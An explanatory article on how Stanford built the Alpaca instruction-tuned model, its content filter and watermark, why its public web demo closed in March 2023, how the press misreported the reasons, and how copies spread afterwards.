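# Stanford's withdrawal of the Alpaca web demo in March 2023

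## What did Stanford release, and how was the demo protected?

Researchers at Stanford University released a language model called Alpaca on 13 March 2023, along with a public web page where anyone could try it. They made Alpaca by retraining an existing model for less than $600. In their own test, it followed written requests about as well as a commercial model from OpenAI. Stanford closed the web page about a week later but left the data and code online.

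Alpaca came from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which studies large models that people adapt to many uses. According to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023), the team had five PhD students and three faculty members. Tatsunori Hashimoto, an assistant professor of computer science, advised all five students.

OpenAI's ChatGPT was less than four months old when Alpaca was released, and GPT-4 and Google's Bard came out the same month. These systems ran on their makers' computers. Outside researchers could send them text and read the replies, but could not examine their inner workings or retrain them without access to the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Alpaca*, their announcement of the model, that they built it because academics had no open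 model that came close to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3.5 generation.

Alpaca is based on LLaMA, a family of language models whose weights Meta began giving to approved researchers in February 2023 under a licence for non-commercial research. LLaMA was awkward to use because, as Willison (2023) explained in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* on the day of Alpaca's release, a plain language model only continues text. A user who wants a poem about pandas has to type "Here is a poem about pandas:" and hope the model continues with one. Instruction tuning, which is further training on pairs of instructions and answers, makes the model respond to requests directly. Stanford made Alpaca by instruction-tuning the smallest LLaMA model, which has 7 billion weights.

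### The recipe

The team needed tens of thousands of instructions with good answers, and paying people to write them would have cost far more than an academic group could spend. Instead, it had an existing strong model generate the training data, using a method called self-instruct from an earlier research project. It started with 175 pairs of instructions and answers that people had written for that project.

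A script then assembled requests to text-davinci-003. Each request began with rules for writing a list of 20 tasks: vary the verbs, write in English, ask only for things a text-only model can do, and keep answers under 100 words. The script then added three examples drawn at random from the 175 and an empty numbered slot, and the model completed the list. tatsu-lab (2023), the group's account on the code-sharing site GitHub, documented several changes to the original method, most of which saved money. The largest saving came from producing 20 instructions at once. The team also kept one answer per instruction, where self-instruct had kept two or three.

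Stanford produced a file of 52,002 examples for under $500, or less than a cent apiece. Each example has an instruction and an answer, and about 40% also include an input, such as an article to summarise.

Next the team fine-tuned LLaMA on the file. In fine-tuning, a program gives the model an instruction, compares the model's predicted answer with the one from text-davinci-003, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. The team made three passes through the data in batches of 128, or roughly 1,200 adjustments. The run took three hours on eight Nvidia A100s, chips for training large models, and cost less than $100.

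The $600 figure therefore covers only the last step. It excludes what Meta spent training LLaMA and what OpenAI spent on the model that generated the answers. Hashimoto wrote to The Stanford Daily that much of Alpaca's performance came from LLaMA, and that the base model remained "a key bottleneck".

### The launch evaluation and the flaws

The five student authors compared Alpaca with text-davinci-003 on the evaluation set from the self-instruct project, which has everyday tasks such as writing emails and social media posts. For each task, a judge picked the better of the two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89.

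That is a win rate of 90/179, or 50.3%. If the comparisons were independent, the standard error is √(0.25/179), about 3.7 percentage points, and the 95% margin is about ±7 points. The true rate could lie anywhere from 43% to 58%, so the test could not rule out a clear advantage for either model. The margin accounts only for sampling error, not for differences between training runs or the fact that the judges had built one of the two models. A later test with crowdworkers put the win rate at 40.7%. The Stanford Hashimoto Group's *Alpaca Model Card* warns that the group had trained only one model of each size and had no good sense of how much the results would vary.

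The team toned down its claim after publication. On launch day, it titled the announcement "A Strong Open-Source Instruction-Following Model" and stated without qualification that Alpaca "behaves similarly" to text-davinci-003. The edited version of *Alpaca* by Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues replaces "Open-Source" with "Replicable", describes the similarity as "qualitative" and based on a "preliminary evaluation", and adds that the test may have been limited in scale and diversity.

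A test of this kind is close to useless as a measure of factual accuracy, because the judges recorded only which answer they preferred, and they could prefer one even when both were false. Many of the tasks also involved few facts. Willison reproduced one of the team's showcase examples, an email congratulating newly admitted Stanford students, which is fluent and warm but contains almost nothing that anyone could check. Alpaca was trained on answers from text-davinci-003, so it copied that model's fluency, manner and brevity, whether or not it had the knowledge to answer correctly.

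Taori and colleagues reported that Alpaca's faults included hallucination, toxicity and stereotypes. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, and the team thought it a common failure for Alpaca "even compared to text-davinci-003". In their example, Alpaca named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. Dar es Salaam is the country's largest city, but Dodoma replaced it as the capital in 1974. In a second example, the model produced a well-written piece of misinformation on request.

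tatsu-lab also warned in the documentation that the team had "not yet fine-tuned the Alpaca model to be safe and harmless". According to the model card, Alpaca was not trained on human feedback, which OpenAI and others use to steer models away from bad answers. The datasheet, tatsu-lab's *Alpaca Instruction Following Dataset*, acknowledges that some of the generated instructions make no sense and that a few answers may be inappropriate. Readers could already learn from the launch material on 13 March that the model made things up.

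### What the team published, and why

Four things went online on the first day:

- the hosted demo, that is, a web page on which visitors used a copy of the model running on Stanford's side
- the 52,000 training examples
- the code that generated them
- the hyperparameters, the settings for the fine-tuning run

The team did not publish Alpaca's weights, because they derive from LLaMA's, and it had asked Meta for guidance on releasing them. It also delayed releasing the training code because the software library the code used did not yet support LLaMA reliably. The delay mattered little, since someone who had LLaMA's weights, the training examples and the settings could build a model much like Alpaca in an afternoon.

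Taori and colleagues defended the release by arguing that a common model and dataset would let academics run controlled experiments on the faults of instruction-following models and look for remedies. They acknowledged the risk that the recipe would show people, "including bad actors", how easily they could make such a model. But they thought the same knowledge might prompt quick defensive work, and they judged that the benefits outweighed the risks.

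The team's second step was to argue that once the recipe was public, releasing the data, weights and training code would add "minimal further risk", because the recipe was so simple. Considering marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people could already do without it, is sensible. But it supports the release less than it seems to here, because the team was itself creating the baseline by publishing the recipe. The argument therefore depends mainly on the first step, where the team offered a judgement without estimating the risks or the benefits. The second step is also weaker for the weights than for the data and code, since a person who downloads finished weights needs neither the $600 nor the skill to train the model.

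The team had to justify the demo separately, because it opened the model to people who had no LLaMA weights, chips or programming experience. The team acknowledged that a demo could spread harmful content more widely and lower the barrier for "spam, fraud, or disinformation". But it argued that visitors would uncover unexpected abilities and failures, and that their reports of worrying behaviour would guide later evaluation. On GitHub the team added that a demo would test Alpaca on a broader audience than five graduate students. It said it was hosting one "for now" while it waited for permission to release the weights, so the demo was partly a substitute for them.

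The team released all of this for research only and prohibited commercial use for three reasons. First, LLaMA's licence was non-commercial, and Alpaca inherited it. Second, OpenAI's terms of use forbade customers to develop competing models with its output, and all of Alpaca's training answers came from OpenAI. That restriction was legally uncertain, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI alignment researcher, told The Stanford Daily that nobody had ever tested one like it in law. Third, the team had "not designed adequate safety measures" for general use, a concern that would have applied even without the contractual restrictions.

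Stanford's documents list three different licences for the training data. The repository's front page lists one that forbids commercial use. The datasheet lists an open-data licence without that ban, but includes a warning against commercial uses that compete with OpenAI. The model card lists a permissive software licence.

### The content filter

The team put two technical safeguards on the demo and added terms of use. The first safeguard was a content filter, which checks text going into or out of a model and blocks listed kinds of harmful content. For this, the team used OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a free online service that gives a submitted piece of text a score between 0 and 1 for each of several categories, along with a yes-or-no flag. The team did not publish the details of its set-up, such as whether it checked visitors' requests as well as the model's answers.

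*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the design of the service. OpenAI trained a classifier to detect five kinds of text: sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. The classifier also gave separate scores for the worst forms of the first three, which were sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and graphic violence. The public service offered seven of these eight categories, leaving out harassment because OpenAI was still working on it.

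OpenAI's moderation service probably still had no harassment category when Alpaca's demo opened. OpenAI's *适度*, a copy of the service's early documentation under a Chinese title meaning "moderation", lists seven of the eight categories, all but harassment. The copy is undated, but it refers to OpenAI's "usage policies", a single set of rules that OpenAI made on 15 February 2023 by merging two older sets. The list is therefore unlikely to be much older than the demo.

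The filter had no category for spam, fraud or falsehood, so it could not have caught any of the three dangers the Stanford team had named, which were spam, fraud and disinformation. A scam email would pass if it was polite. The sentence about Dar es Salaam would also pass, because the classifier sorts text by kind and cannot check whether a statement is true. A year and a half later, OpenAI added a category for advice on wrongdoing, the closest it came to one for fraud, as it announced in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024).

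The team told visitors that the filter removed "harmful content as defined by OpenAI's usage policies", which hid this gap because those policies covered much more than the filter did. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023) also prohibited malware, fraudulent or deceptive activity, political campaigning and tailored legal advice from unqualified sources, none of which had a category in the moderation service.

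The filter missed some harmful text even in the categories it covered. Markov and colleagues measured it with a score that combines the share of flagged texts that deserve the flag with the share of bad texts that the filter catches. A perfect filter scores 1. On public test data, theirs scored 0.97 for sexual content, 0.80 for hateful content, 0.74 for violence and only 0.61 for graphic violence. They reported trouble with misspellings and deliberate disguises. English made up about 95% of the training samples, and they had not rigorously tested the filter on other languages. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots, includes requests for sexual and violent stories that a version of the same filter let through, although it covered both subjects.

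Stanford was also using the service for something that OpenAI did not support. In *New and improved content moderation tooling*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) wrote that it was free for text from OpenAI's own models, but that OpenAI did "not support monitoring of third-party traffic". The early documentation repeats the restriction. Alpaca's answers came from a LLaMA model outside OpenAI's service, so they were third-party traffic on any ordinary reading. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI had agreed to an exception. The classifier may also have been less accurate on the demo's text, because OpenAI had tuned it partly on traffic from its own customers, which may have looked different from text produced by a new model and a curious public.

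### The watermark and the terms of use

The second safeguard was a watermark in Alpaca's answers, a statistical pattern in the choice of words that someone could later use to recognise the text as Alpaca's. It did not block any answers. Stanford took the method from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023).

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each new token, the watermarking program applies a fixed formula to the previous token to split the whole vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list in a way that looks random. It then slightly raises the scores of all the green tokens, so the model picks them more often. This usually decides the choice when several words would do equally well, and has almost no effect when only one word fits. A reader notices no difference, but anyone who knows the formula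 can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens.

The count goes into a standard test:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

T is the number of tokens in the text, G is the number of green tokens, and γ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Text written without knowledge of the lists should have about γT green tokens by chance. The numerator is the surplus over that number, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the count, so z is the surplus measured in standard deviations. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest calling a text watermarked when z is above 4, which in theory happens for about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts.

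The watermark is easier to detect in longer text. Suppose that half the vocabulary is green (γ = 0.5) and that 70% of an answer's tokens are green. A 50-token answer then has 35 green tokens, compared with 25 expected by chance, so z = 10/√12.5, or about 2.8. A 200-token answer has 140, compared with 100 expected by chance, so z = 40/√50, or about 5.7. Only the longer answer passes the threshold, which at this share of green tokens takes more than 100 tokens. These numbers are illustrative; Stanford did not publish its settings.

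The watermark works well under good conditions. Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated about 500 news-like passages of 200 tokens each and detected 98.4% of them at the threshold of 4. In most of the passages they missed, the model had little choice of words, often because it was repeating memorised text. Alpaca's output would have been harder to detect because its answers were short. The rules for its training data called for answers under 100 words, and the team noted that Alpaca's answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's. A one-line reply about a capital city also leaves almost no choice of words, so the watermark would have been faintest in the kind of answer where a hallucination is easiest to spot.

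The false-alarm rate is also in some doubt. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), which proposes a rival method, reports that the z-test flagged unmarked text more often than its theory allows. Only people who have the formula that generates the lists can use the test. Stanford wrote that the watermark would let "others" detect Alpaca's text "with some probability", but its list of released items did not include a detector.

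The last safeguard was the terms of use, which limited visitors to non-commercial uses that LLaMA's licence allowed. The terms relied on visitors choosing to obey them. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that people could get around the safeguards once the model's weights were released, or by training a model of their own. They wrote that they hoped mainly to set an example for how others release such models.

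## Why did the demo close, and what did the press say?

Stanford said it closed the demo because the demo had mostly served its purpose, cost money to host, and had inadequate content filters. Several news outlets reported that Alpaca went offline because it hallucinated, which was not one of Stanford's stated reasons. Less than three months later, two US senators repeated a version of that claim to Meta's chief executive.

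### Stanford's statement

Taori and colleagues wrote that they took the demo down "given the hosting costs and the inadequacies of our content filters". In the same two-sentence explanation, at the top of their announcement, they wrote that they had set out to share their research in an accessible way and had "mostly achieved this goal". A spokesperson for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which supported the project, gave the same text to the technology news site The Register, and CRFM gave it to another outlet.

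The Stanford team closed the demo because it had less left to achieve, while the bills and risks would continue for as long as it stayed up. The team did not say whether cost or the problems with the filters mattered more, or whether either alone would have been enough.

The goal in the statement is narrower than the team's goals at launch, which included collecting visitors' reports of failures. The statement omits what visitors reported, which would be the best evidence of what went wrong, and whether their reports influenced the decision.

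Stanford posted a differently worded notice in the project's code repository, thanking the community for its feedback and describing the demo as "suspended until further notice" without giving a reason. That wording suggests the demo could return, whereas the statement sounds final. Neither notice has a date, so the team may have paused the demo first and later closed it permanently, or it may have chosen its words loosely.

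### When the demo closed

The Stanford Daily reported on 2 April that the researchers had shut down the demo on 21 March, "less than a week" after its release. Alpaca came out on 13 March, eight days before the reported shutdown, so those two details conflict.

The demo may have closed slightly before the 21st. Solomon wrote in *Elon Musk's Vision for AI Has Been Turned on Its Head*, an opinion column for The Western Journal, that The Register had reported the closure "late Monday night". That Monday was 20 March, since Willison noted on launch day that 13 March was a Monday. The spokesperson described the decision in the past tense, so the demo was already down when The Register published.

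Solomon is not a careful source. The column dates the release of Meta's LLaMA code to a week earlier, but Meta released it in February. Still, the column's argument did not depend on the weekday, and the weekday is compatible with The Stanford Daily's date if the newspaper took that date from The Register's article. The Register is based in Britain, where it is already Tuesday morning when it is late Monday night in the United States.

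*The Model That Changes Everything*, a YouTube video made less than 72 hours after the release, includes tests of the demo, so the demo was still running on about 16 March. It most likely closed on 20 March or shortly before, after about a week.

### What hosting may have cost

A team could afford to train a model but not to keep it online, because hosting costs continue for as long as the model is available. Fine-tuning Alpaca took eight chips for three hours, or 24 chip-hours, and cost less than $100. Running one chip for a day also uses 24 chip-hours, so at the same rate it costs up to $100 a day.

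Running one chip for eight days would have cost up to $800, more than the team spent on the training data and fine-tuning combined. Eight chips would have cost up to $6,400 over the same period and up to $24,000 over a 30-day month, or 40 times the advertised price of the model. The monthly figure matters most to the decision because closing the demo could save only future spending.

These sums are only an illustration, because Stanford has not published a bill, a list of hardware or a count of visitors, and the real cost could have been much lower. Willison gave the size of the 7-billion-parameter model as 13.48 gigabytes in its standard format, which fits easily on one of the 80-gigabyte chips the team used for training. A cheaper chip could also have run it. More chips are needed when many people use the model at once, because it does a fresh calculation with its weights for every token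 of every answer. The operator also has to pay for the chips when nobody is visiting, unless it turns them off and makes the next visitor wait.

*linkpost alpaca 7b release*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces the YouTube video's description, including the demo's web address. The address belonged to ngrok, a service that makes a program running on someone's own computer reachable from the public internet. Developers often use it for quick demonstrations. The team may therefore have served Alpaca from university machines, although ngrok works equally well with rented ones. If they used university machines, the main drawback would have been that other researchers could not use the chips.

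The demo also took staff time. Taori and colleagues thanked an engineer, Yifan Mai, for helping to deploy it. To keep it online, someone would have had to maintain it and repair the filters, even though the project's authors thought it had mostly achieved its purpose.

### What "inadequacies" could mean

Stanford did not explain what was wrong with the filters. It referred to them in the plural, although the launch announcement described only one. The team could have added another during the week, or the plural could be loose wording.

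The simplest explanation is that harmful text got through. OpenAI's moderation service missed a good deal of violent and hateful text in OpenAI's own tests, and a team would learn about such failures only after the public began using the demo. But there is no direct evidence. Solomon wrote that Alpaca was producing "plenty of wildly offensive text" without giving an example or a source, and none of the news reports on the closure includes a harmful answer that a visitor got from the demo.

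Alternatively, the filter may have worked as designed but covered too little. It had no category for spam, fraud or falsehood, all of which worried the team. The launch announcement included an example that the filter could not have been expected to catch. When asked to argue that 42 is the best seed for training AI models, Alpaca wrote an answer that was polite, persuasive and entirely false. A seed is the arbitrary number from which a program generates its random choices, so no seed is best in general.

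The team itself had published the example, which counts against this reading. If falsehoods of this kind were unacceptable in a public demo, the team already had reason not to open one. The gap in the filter could still have contributed to the closure if visitors exploited it more than the team expected, or if the team realised only later how narrow the filter was.

A filter can also be inadequate because it blocks too much, such as a history student's question about a massacre, but this is the least likely of the three readings. Nothing in the coverage suggests that visitors complained of this, and the team could have raised the score at which it blocked an answer instead of closing the demo.

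The YouTube video shows what it was like to use the demo, but its tests concern accuracy. The reviewer asked for an animal whose name begins with the same letter as the capital of France, and Alpaca answered "elephant". Alpaca also failed a mathematics question every time, however the reviewer phrased it. It answered a multiple-choice legal question correctly about four times in five.

None of this points to a filter problem, and other chatbots made similar mistakes. Given the same animal question, ChatGPT answered "lion" and GPT-4 answered "ferret". Both also got the legal question wrong, but their makers kept them online. Public chatbots commonly gave wrong answers in March 2023, so such answers are a poor explanation for the Alpaca demo's closure.

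### How the explanation changed in the press

The Register reported the closure first, on 20 or 21 March depending on the time zone. Solomon and Futurism, both crediting The Register, gave safety and cost as the reasons. Within days, hallucination was also being cited as a reason, though it is unclear which outlet cited it first.

That week, Gizmodo published *Stanford Researchers Take Down Alpaca AI Due to ‘Hallucinations’ and Rising Costs*. Stanford had not answered Gizmodo's request for comment by publication. Gizmodo took the statement from The Register and the rest of Stanford's remarks from the launch announcement. It listed rising costs, safety concerns and hallucinations as the causes in its opening paragraph, but further down it wrote, "There's no word about exactly what went wrong." Gizmodo's headline thus gave a definite cause that its reporting had not established.

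The technology site TechSpot presented hallucination as Stanford's own explanation. In *Stanford pulls Alpaca chatbot citing "hallucinations," costs, and safety concerns*, Jeffrey wrote that the university took Alpaca offline after it started hallucinating, and "added" that cost and safety were also factors. Stanford's statement, which Jeffrey quoted in the next paragraph, did not cite hallucination. Jeffrey also called the statement's phrase about content filters "code for 'the internet ruined our model'" and compared Alpaca to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post offensive messages in 2016. The comparison is misleading because Tay learned from the people who talked to it, whereas Stanford trained Alpaca on a fixed file and never described it as learning from visitors.

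Futurism was more cautious, writing that Alpaca "might have been" too good an imitation of ChatGPT, including its tendency to spread misinformation. It acknowledged that the researchers had not given all the specifics and said the problems were "not hard to imagine". But it also said safety was the more important of the two concerns, though Stanford's statement did not rank them.

The account of the costs changed in a similar way. Stanford had mentioned "hosting costs" without saying whether they were rising. Gizmodo called them "rising", Jeffrey called them "increasing", and Solomon's column called them "skyrocketing". None of the three gave a figure. The costs may well have risen as the demo became popular, but that too was a guess.

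CRFM sent its statement directly to the trade publication AI Business and confirmed that it had taken down only the demo. AI Business' article, *That Was Fast*, has no visible date, but the filename of its image indicates that the picture was made on 24 March, so the article probably appeared that day or soon after. Despite this access, AI Business stated the hallucination story more firmly than anyone else, writing that Alpaca gave false answers "to the point where the team opted to take the model down". It wrote in the headline that Stanford had pulled the demo "for Hallucinating", but quoted the real reasons in the line beneath.

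AI Business also wrote that the team had blamed Alpaca's hallucinations on its small size, but that explanation does not appear in the current version of the announcement. Taori and colleagues called Alpaca "relatively lightweight" to explain why it would be convenient to study, and they traced its other likely limitations to LLaMA and the training data.

On 27 March the trade site Voicebot published *Stanford Closes Meta LLaMA-Based Alpaca Generative AI Demo Over Safety and Cost*, whose headline closely follows the statement. Voicebot did discuss hallucination, but as a flaw the team had acknowledged when it opened the demo. The Stanford Daily also quoted cost and filters as the reasons and gave no others. It had written comments from Hashimoto, the professor who advised the students, but published none about the closure.

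The short statement is the only explanation Stanford is known to have given reporters for closing the demo. The material on hallucination came from the launch announcement, which the team had written a week earlier to explain why Alpaca was worth studying. Reporters combined the two documents and presented hallucination, a flaw the team had already described, as a cause of the closure.

### The senators' letter

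On 6 June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and the senior minority-party member of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the spread of LLaMA beyond the researchers Meta had approved. Within days of LLaMA's announcement, anyone had been able to download the full model through the file-sharing system BitTorrent. The senators asked what Meta had done to assess and limit the risks, and requested answers by 15 June.

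They used Alpaca as an example of what had already gone wrong, writing that Stanford's chatbot had come down shortly after release "over providing incorrect information and troubling responses". The footnote cites only the Gizmodo article. The letter omits the hosting costs, which Gizmodo had included even in its headline, and the content filters. "Troubling responses" could loosely describe what a poor filter lets through, but "incorrect information" comes from Gizmodo's inference, which the letter presents as fact.

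The senators accepted that open models help researchers find and fix flaws, and that they keep a few companies from dominating the field. But they argued that criminals will always have access to a model once anyone has downloaded it, whereas a company can update or restrict a model it runs itself. Christopher Manning, director of the Stanford AI Lab, replied in an interview with VentureBeat that LLaMA was smaller and less capable than the leading commercial models, and that it is often better to regulate uses than availability. Vipul Ved Prakash, whose company Together was building open models, told VentureBeat that spammers already had much cheaper tools.

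Alpaca was a poor example for the senators' argument. They cited it in a passage about the possible abuse of LLaMA, but a chatbot that gives a visitor a wrong answer is malfunctioning, not being abused. Stanford also controlled the demo and switched it off when dissatisfied with it, which is the kind of control the senators wanted developers to keep. VentureBeat's article does not mention Alpaca, so it did not correct the error.

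### The case for the press account

The reporters who blamed hallucination had some grounds. The team had named hallucination as a common failure and disinformation as a risk of a public demo. It closed the demo a week later and cited poor filters, so it is reasonable to suspect that false answers were part of the problem. If "inadequacies" meant that the filter covered too little, the team may even have been referring to its inability to stop falsehoods. Institutions also tend to keep such statements short and may leave out embarrassing details.

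The word "safety" is easier to defend because content filters are a safety measure. A headline that gives safety and cost as the reasons for the closure is therefore a fair summary of what Stanford said.

Blaming hallucination for the closure means also assuming that the failures of the filters involved false answers and that these failures influenced the decision. No outlet had evidence for either assumption. The timing also counts against the theory, since the team knew about the false answers before it opened the demo to the public. Something else could have changed during the week, such as the volume of false answers or how people used them, but Stanford has not said so.

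## What did closing the demo change?

Closing the demo took Stanford's own copy of Alpaca offline, but the public still had nearly everything needed to make another. People outside the university had already started making copies, and about three weeks after the closure Stanford published the model's weights in an indirect form. AI Business noted soon after the closure that the training examples and fine-tuning code could still be downloaded. The fine-tuning code had not been ready on launch day, so the team must have added it in the meantime.

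| | At launch (13 March) | Just after the closure (late March) | Mid-April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted demo | Open | Closed | Closed |
| 52,000 training examples | Public | Public | Public |
| Code that generated the examples | Public | Public | Public |
| Fine-tuning code | Promised | Public | Public |
| Alpaca's weights | Not released | Not released | Released as a difference from LLaMA's |

### The weight diff

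Stanford released the weights as a "weight diff", a file of the differences between Alpaca's weights and LLaMA's. Stanford made Alpaca by fine-tuning LLaMA, which adjusted LLaMA's existing weights, so almost every weight in Alpaca has a counterpart in LLaMA. If a LLaMA weight is 0.42 and the matching entry in the diff is −0.03, Alpaca's weight is 0.42 + (−0.03) = 0.39. Someone who has only the diff cannot work out the 0.39.

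A short program, *weight_diff.py* by Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), does this sum for all 7 billion weights. It then checks for damaged files by adding up the recovered weights and comparing the total with the correct one, about 50,637.18. The program runs on an ordinary processor, but the computer needs more than 50 gigabytes of memory to hold both sets of numbers. It does no training, so the user doesn't need the training data or a rented chip.

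The upload history of Tatsu Lab's *alpaca-7b-wdiff* (2023), the group's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, confirms that the team added the diff on 13 April. The public may have first seen the page a few days later, since the history only records when files were uploaded, and the team was still editing the licence and instructions on 16 April.

Meta's licence explains why Stanford did not post the finished model. The *LLaMA LICENSE AGREEMENT* let approved users share modified versions for non-commercial research, but they could not transfer their permission to others without Meta's written consent. A complete copy of Alpaca would have given its recipients a lightly altered LLaMA without their applying to Meta. The diff is useless without LLaMA, so in principle each user still had to apply to Meta first. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open models are, also attributes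 the use of a diff to Alpaca being based on LLaMA.

Stanford asked Meta for guidance on releasing the weights but did not publish Meta's reply. Stanford released the weights as a diff, which suggests that Meta had not agreed to a full release, but the team may have chosen a diff out of caution.

### The LLaMA leak

The diff could not keep Alpaca from unapproved users, because they had another way to get LLaMA. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, a user of the message board 4chan posted a BitTorrent link to the entire package soon after Meta began taking applications. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Meta did not deny the leak and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers. By 8 March, five days before Alpaca came out, Fortune (2023) was reporting that anyone could download,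 modify and use LLaMA.

Meta tried to limit the spread with takedown requests. In one notice dated 20 March, Meta (2023) complained to GitHub about material it believed helped people download its property. GitHub applied the notice to 403 repositories, an original and its copies. But BitTorrent users download files from one another's computers, so removing pages from GitHub could not delete the files they already had.

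Anyone with a leaked copy of LLaMA could add Stanford's diff to it and get Alpaca, though doing so would break Meta's terms. Releasing a diff let Stanford respect its agreement with Meta by not handing over LLaMA itself, but it did little to prevent misuse.

### Alpaca-LoRA and other copies

Many people did not wait for the diff. Eric J. Wang, a Stanford graduate, made an independent version called Alpaca-LoRA. The files in *Alpaca-LoRA* (2023) date from 13 and 14 March, although The Stanford Daily dated its publication to late March. By the evening of the 14th, one day after Stanford's launch, the project had training code, a set of trained weights and a notebook for trying the model on Google's computers. Its script downloaded LLaMA from Hugging Face automatically. Wang's to-do list included "Better disclaimers about why using LLaMA without permission is very bad!"

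Wang trained the model in under five hours on one RTX 4090, a graphics card sold for gaming, whereas Stanford had used eight data-centre chips. Wang needed less computing power because of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a model without changing its original weights.

A language model stores most of its weights in large tables. One such table in LLaMA has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every one. LoRA keeps the table W fixed and learns a correction to it as the product of two thin tables, B and A:

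W′ = W + BA

If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, their product is a 4,096-by-4,096 table of corrections, but B and A together contain only 65,536 numbers, 0.4% as many as the program had to learn before. The correction cannot take every possible form, but it is often good enough to teach a model to follow instructions.

This reduces the memory needed because training a model takes much more memory than storing it. A typical training program keeps four numbers for each weight it adjusts: the weight, the direction to change it in, and two running averages based on earlier steps. At 4 bytes per number, 7 billion weights need 7 × 4 × 4 = 112 gigabytes. With LoRA, the program keeps the three extra numbers only for the thin tables, which reduces the total to about 7 × 4 = 28 gigabytes, as tatsu-lab calculated in Stanford's documentation. Wang also used software that stores each fixed weight in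 a single byte, which reduces the 28 gigabytes to about 7, less than the 24 available on an RTX 4090.

Wang judged Alpaca-LoRA's results comparable to Stanford's, "though possibly with more minor mistakes". Stanford's model wrote a correct program for a standard beginner's exercise, while Alpaca-LoRA wrote a faulty one. Both models named Emmanuel Macron, the country's president, when asked about the king of France in 2019. Closing Stanford's demo did nothing to reduce such errors in the copies.

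Alpaca-LoRA soon had a public web demo too. The upload history of tloen's *alpaca-lora* (2023), Wang's Hugging Face page, shows that the demo's code was uploaded on 16 March, while Stanford's demo was still running. The Stanford Daily found the Alpaca-LoRA demo live on 2 April, so people with only a web browser had a substitute within two weeks of the closure, and probably immediately. The Alpaca-LoRA demo later stopped working.

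Others were copying the full recipe. Willison (2023), in *16th March 2023*, linked to step-by-step instructions from Replicate, a company that had trained its own Alpaca, for doing the same on rented chips. The same day, a Hugging Face user began the page for another copy, chavinlo's *alpaca-native* (2023). Its model card, which also appears on maicomputer's *alpaca-native*, describes the model as a replica trained on Stanford's original instructions.

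By 2 April, more than 2,400 GitHub users had made their own copies of Stanford's repository. Copying a repository duplicates only its files, and most of these users may never have trained a model, although The Stanford Daily described each copy as the user's "own iteration of the model". Still, the copies would have survived if Stanford had deleted the original.

### Did the closure reduce risk?

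Closing the demo arguably made a difference because the demo was easy to use. Someone who wanted an abusive message on a whim would probably not spend an evening setting up a model to write it. The closure also meant that Stanford itself no longer served harmful text, which a university can reasonably care about even when people could get the same text elsewhere.

The benefit was smaller than it seems, because casual users had alternatives. They could use ChatGPT, which had OpenAI's safeguards, or Alpaca-LoRA, whose documentation mentions neither a content filter nor a watermark. Stanford's filter and watermark worked only on the demo, so visitors who switched to an independent copy lost both, and the closure may have slightly increased the risk for them.

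Closing the demo changed very little for a determined user. A spammer who needed thousands of messages would do better with a private copy of the model than with a shared web page that had a filter and a watermark. Stanford had published everything needed to make a copy except LLaMA. tatsu-lab reported that its public training command produced a model "of similar quality" to the one in the demo. Taori and colleagues had acknowledged at launch that users could get around the safeguards by training their own model.

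Withholding the recipe would not have prevented such copies for long, either. Douwe Kiela, an adjunct professor at Stanford who had worked on AI at Facebook, told The Stanford Daily that "the race was on" to instruction-tune LLaMA as soon as it came out, and that somebody was going to be first.

Stanford shut down the demo partly because its filters were inadequate, then released the diff, which let people run the model with no filter. The two decisions are consistent if the team was mainly worried about what it served to anonymous visitors and thought the weights added little to what people could already do. By April the second assumption was fair, since anyone with LLaMA could train an Alpaca cheaply or download Wang's corrections.

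The closure probably reduced misuse a little, mostly among people who would not bother to look for another model. This estimate is based on what different users could do, because there is no public count of harmful uses of Alpaca before or after the closure.

### What the demo gave research

The closure also stopped the team from collecting real questions from the public, which it had already begun to use. Hashimoto told The Stanford Daily that the group had no plans to make a larger Alpaca or more datasets of the same kind, and that the interesting work was developing methods on top of Alpaca. Two months after the closure, all five student authors and several colleagues published such a project. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) presented tools for studying how to train models on human preferences, with other language models replacing most of the paid human judges.

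For test instructions that resembled what people really ask, the paper AlpacaFarm used 200 chosen by hand from records of what visitors had typed into the demo. The selection left out personal information, toxic or unsafe questions, and questions about the chatbot itself. The demo's terms of use did not allow publication of these instructions, so the paper combined five public test sets into one of 805 instructions and used the private 200 to check it.

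The researchers measured how often simulated judges preferred the answers of each of 11 systems to those of text-davinci-003, once with the public instructions and once with the private ones from the demo. The two sets of win rates had an r² of 0.97, meaning a straight line predicting one from the other accounts for 97% of the variation. Others could therefore use the public set and expect roughly the same ranking as the demo's questions would have given.

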